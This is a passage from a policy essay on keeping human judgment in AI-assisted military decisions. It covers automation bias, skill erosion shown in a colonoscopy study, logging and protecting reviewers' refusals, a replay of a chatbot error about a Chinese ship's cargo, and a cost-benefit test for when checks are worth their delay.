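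Teaching people about AI may also help, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* is about the experiment in which cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. That study compared the two groups but didn't test any course.

Training also has to keep up with the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars because drivers could misuse the driver-assistance system. The company sent out a software update with more warnings but provided no training or certification, and drivers didn't have to read the summary of changes. The researchers recommend qualification standards for users of such systems. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust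 over to others. Under Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of their release, an officer who has learned where one model fails may soon be working with another that fails elsewhere, and would need a new drill after each change.

### Practising without the machine

People who always work with AI may become worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

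The drop might have other causes. The study didn't randomize patients, the two groups may have differed in health, and the season had changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' skill would have recovered. The Polish study shouldn't be treated as conclusive, since Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have now run a prospective trial with doctors of different experience levels (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026).

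If strategists lose skill in the same way, the remedy is regular exercises in which staffs analyse a crisis and write plans without software. These exercises take time from other training, and officers may dismiss them as nostalgia, but they are the only direct way to learn what a headquarters could do if an enemy cut its networks. They matter most for young analysts, because the Polish doctors had learned their work before the AI arrived, while an analyst who has used a chatbot since her first day may never have acquired the skill.

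### Records, refusals and blame

A useful log records what a reviewer saw, how long she looked at it and what she decided. A sudden change in the share of nominated targets she refuses can be a warning. If that share falls from 6 percent to 0.5 percent in the week the target list doubles, a supervisor should ask why.

In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for reports after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Reporting the successes is as important as investigating the failures, because it lets the boards compare the two.

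Logs can also be wrong. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also discuss, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Their employer trusted the computer records despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. An officer under investigation should therefore be able to challenge the log.

Protecting reviewers who refuse may do more good than training them to notice more mistakes. In the earlier example, a reviewer noticed half the mistakes, refused in 60 percent of those cases, and had 90 percent of her refusals respected, so she stopped 27 mistakes in 100. If she felt safe enough to refuse in 90 percent of the cases where she noticed a mistake, she would stop about 40. Training that helped her notice 70 percent of the mistakes would stop only about 38.

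Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. An army could similarly promise not to punish anyone who stops a strike because of a reasonable doubt, even if the target proves genuine. Some real targets would then escape. The promise would also be hard to enforce, because a superior could punish an officer years later by passing her over for promotion.

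### The ship report, replayed

We can only guess how these designs would have affected the false report on the Chinese ship, and some of them may already have existed on paper.

| Design | Step it might have stopped | How |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | The analyst's question to the chatbot | A specialist in nuclear equipment would have identified the cargo |
| Written assessment first | The analyst's acceptance of the answer | Her own note might have shown that the manifest didn't support it |
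| Checkable explanation | The analyst's acceptance of the answer | A link to the relevant line might have exposed the mistake |
| Marked sources | The report's circulation | Readers would have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Organised dissent | The decision to intercept | Somebody would have had to argue that the cargo was innocent |
| Slower review | The launch of the aircraft | Officials would have had to read the original intelligence first |
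| Planted errors | Any step | People might have been readier to suspect a fluent report |
| Protected refusal | Any step after the report | Anyone with doubts could have raised them at less risk |

Marked sources and slower review look the most promising, because neither depends on the analyst recognising her own mistake. The check that stopped the boarding resembled a slower review, but it came when aircraft were already in the air. Requiring analysts to use government software might not have helped. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* cites a former senior official who said internal government tools aren't necessarily very different from commercial ones.

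### A rival who skips the checks

All these designs take time, and a rival that uses none of them may act first. The Cipher Brief complains that China can put its technology companies to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States has to pass a bill first. This complaint is about how fast a country adopts AI, and a country that adopts a system in a month can still take a day over each decision to use force. But speed also matters within a battle. If one side needs ten minutes to approve a strike on a launcher that moves after five, the strike will miss.

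Defenders of the checks can answer that acting quickly on a false belief is no advantage. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship an hour earlier, they would still have caused the crisis with Beijing.

Which side is right depends on the case. Let q be the chance that the belief is false, c the share of false beliefs that a check would catch, H the harm of acting on a false belief, and L the loss from the delay if the belief is true. A check is worthwhile when

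q × c × H > (1 − q) × L

For the ship, q is 0.7, c is 1, H is 30 and L is 2 (a one-in-ten chance of losing 20). The left side is 21 and the right side is 0.6, so the check is well worth making. For an air defence crew, suppose that one alarm in ten is false and a check would catch 60 percent of false alarms. Shooting down a friendly aircraft does 100 units of harm, and a missile that arrives during the check does 500. The left side is then 6 and the right side is 450, so the crew should fire. If 82 percent of alarms were false, as in the earlier Patriot example, the two sides would be about 49 and 90. The crew should still fire, but the margin would be much smaller.

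The objection therefore holds when the system is usually right and a delay of seconds or minutes would lose what the force is trying to protect. In those cases, people should judge beforehand by deciding what the system may fire at. The reply holds when the opportunity will last, the belief could easily be false, and the act is hard to undo. Boarding a foreign ship or starting a war usually meets those conditions.

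The reply has two weaknesses. First, a rival that skips the checks may still be right most of the time, and could gain more from its correct strikes than it loses from the wrong ones. Second, if it acts on a false belief, its victim suffers too. If a neighbour mistakes a military exercise for an invasion and attacks, it gains nothing by its haste, but the government it attacked is still at war. That government has its own reasons to want the neighbour's officials to check, and may have to help them, for instance by announcing exercises early and answering the telephone at night.

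Governments can also do much of the checking before decisions become urgent. War on the Rocks argues that a redesigned process could use AI to improve oversight while keeping up with the pace of operations. Some checks don't require such a process. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in Minab by 2019, and the United States then had almost seven years to correct the record before the war began.
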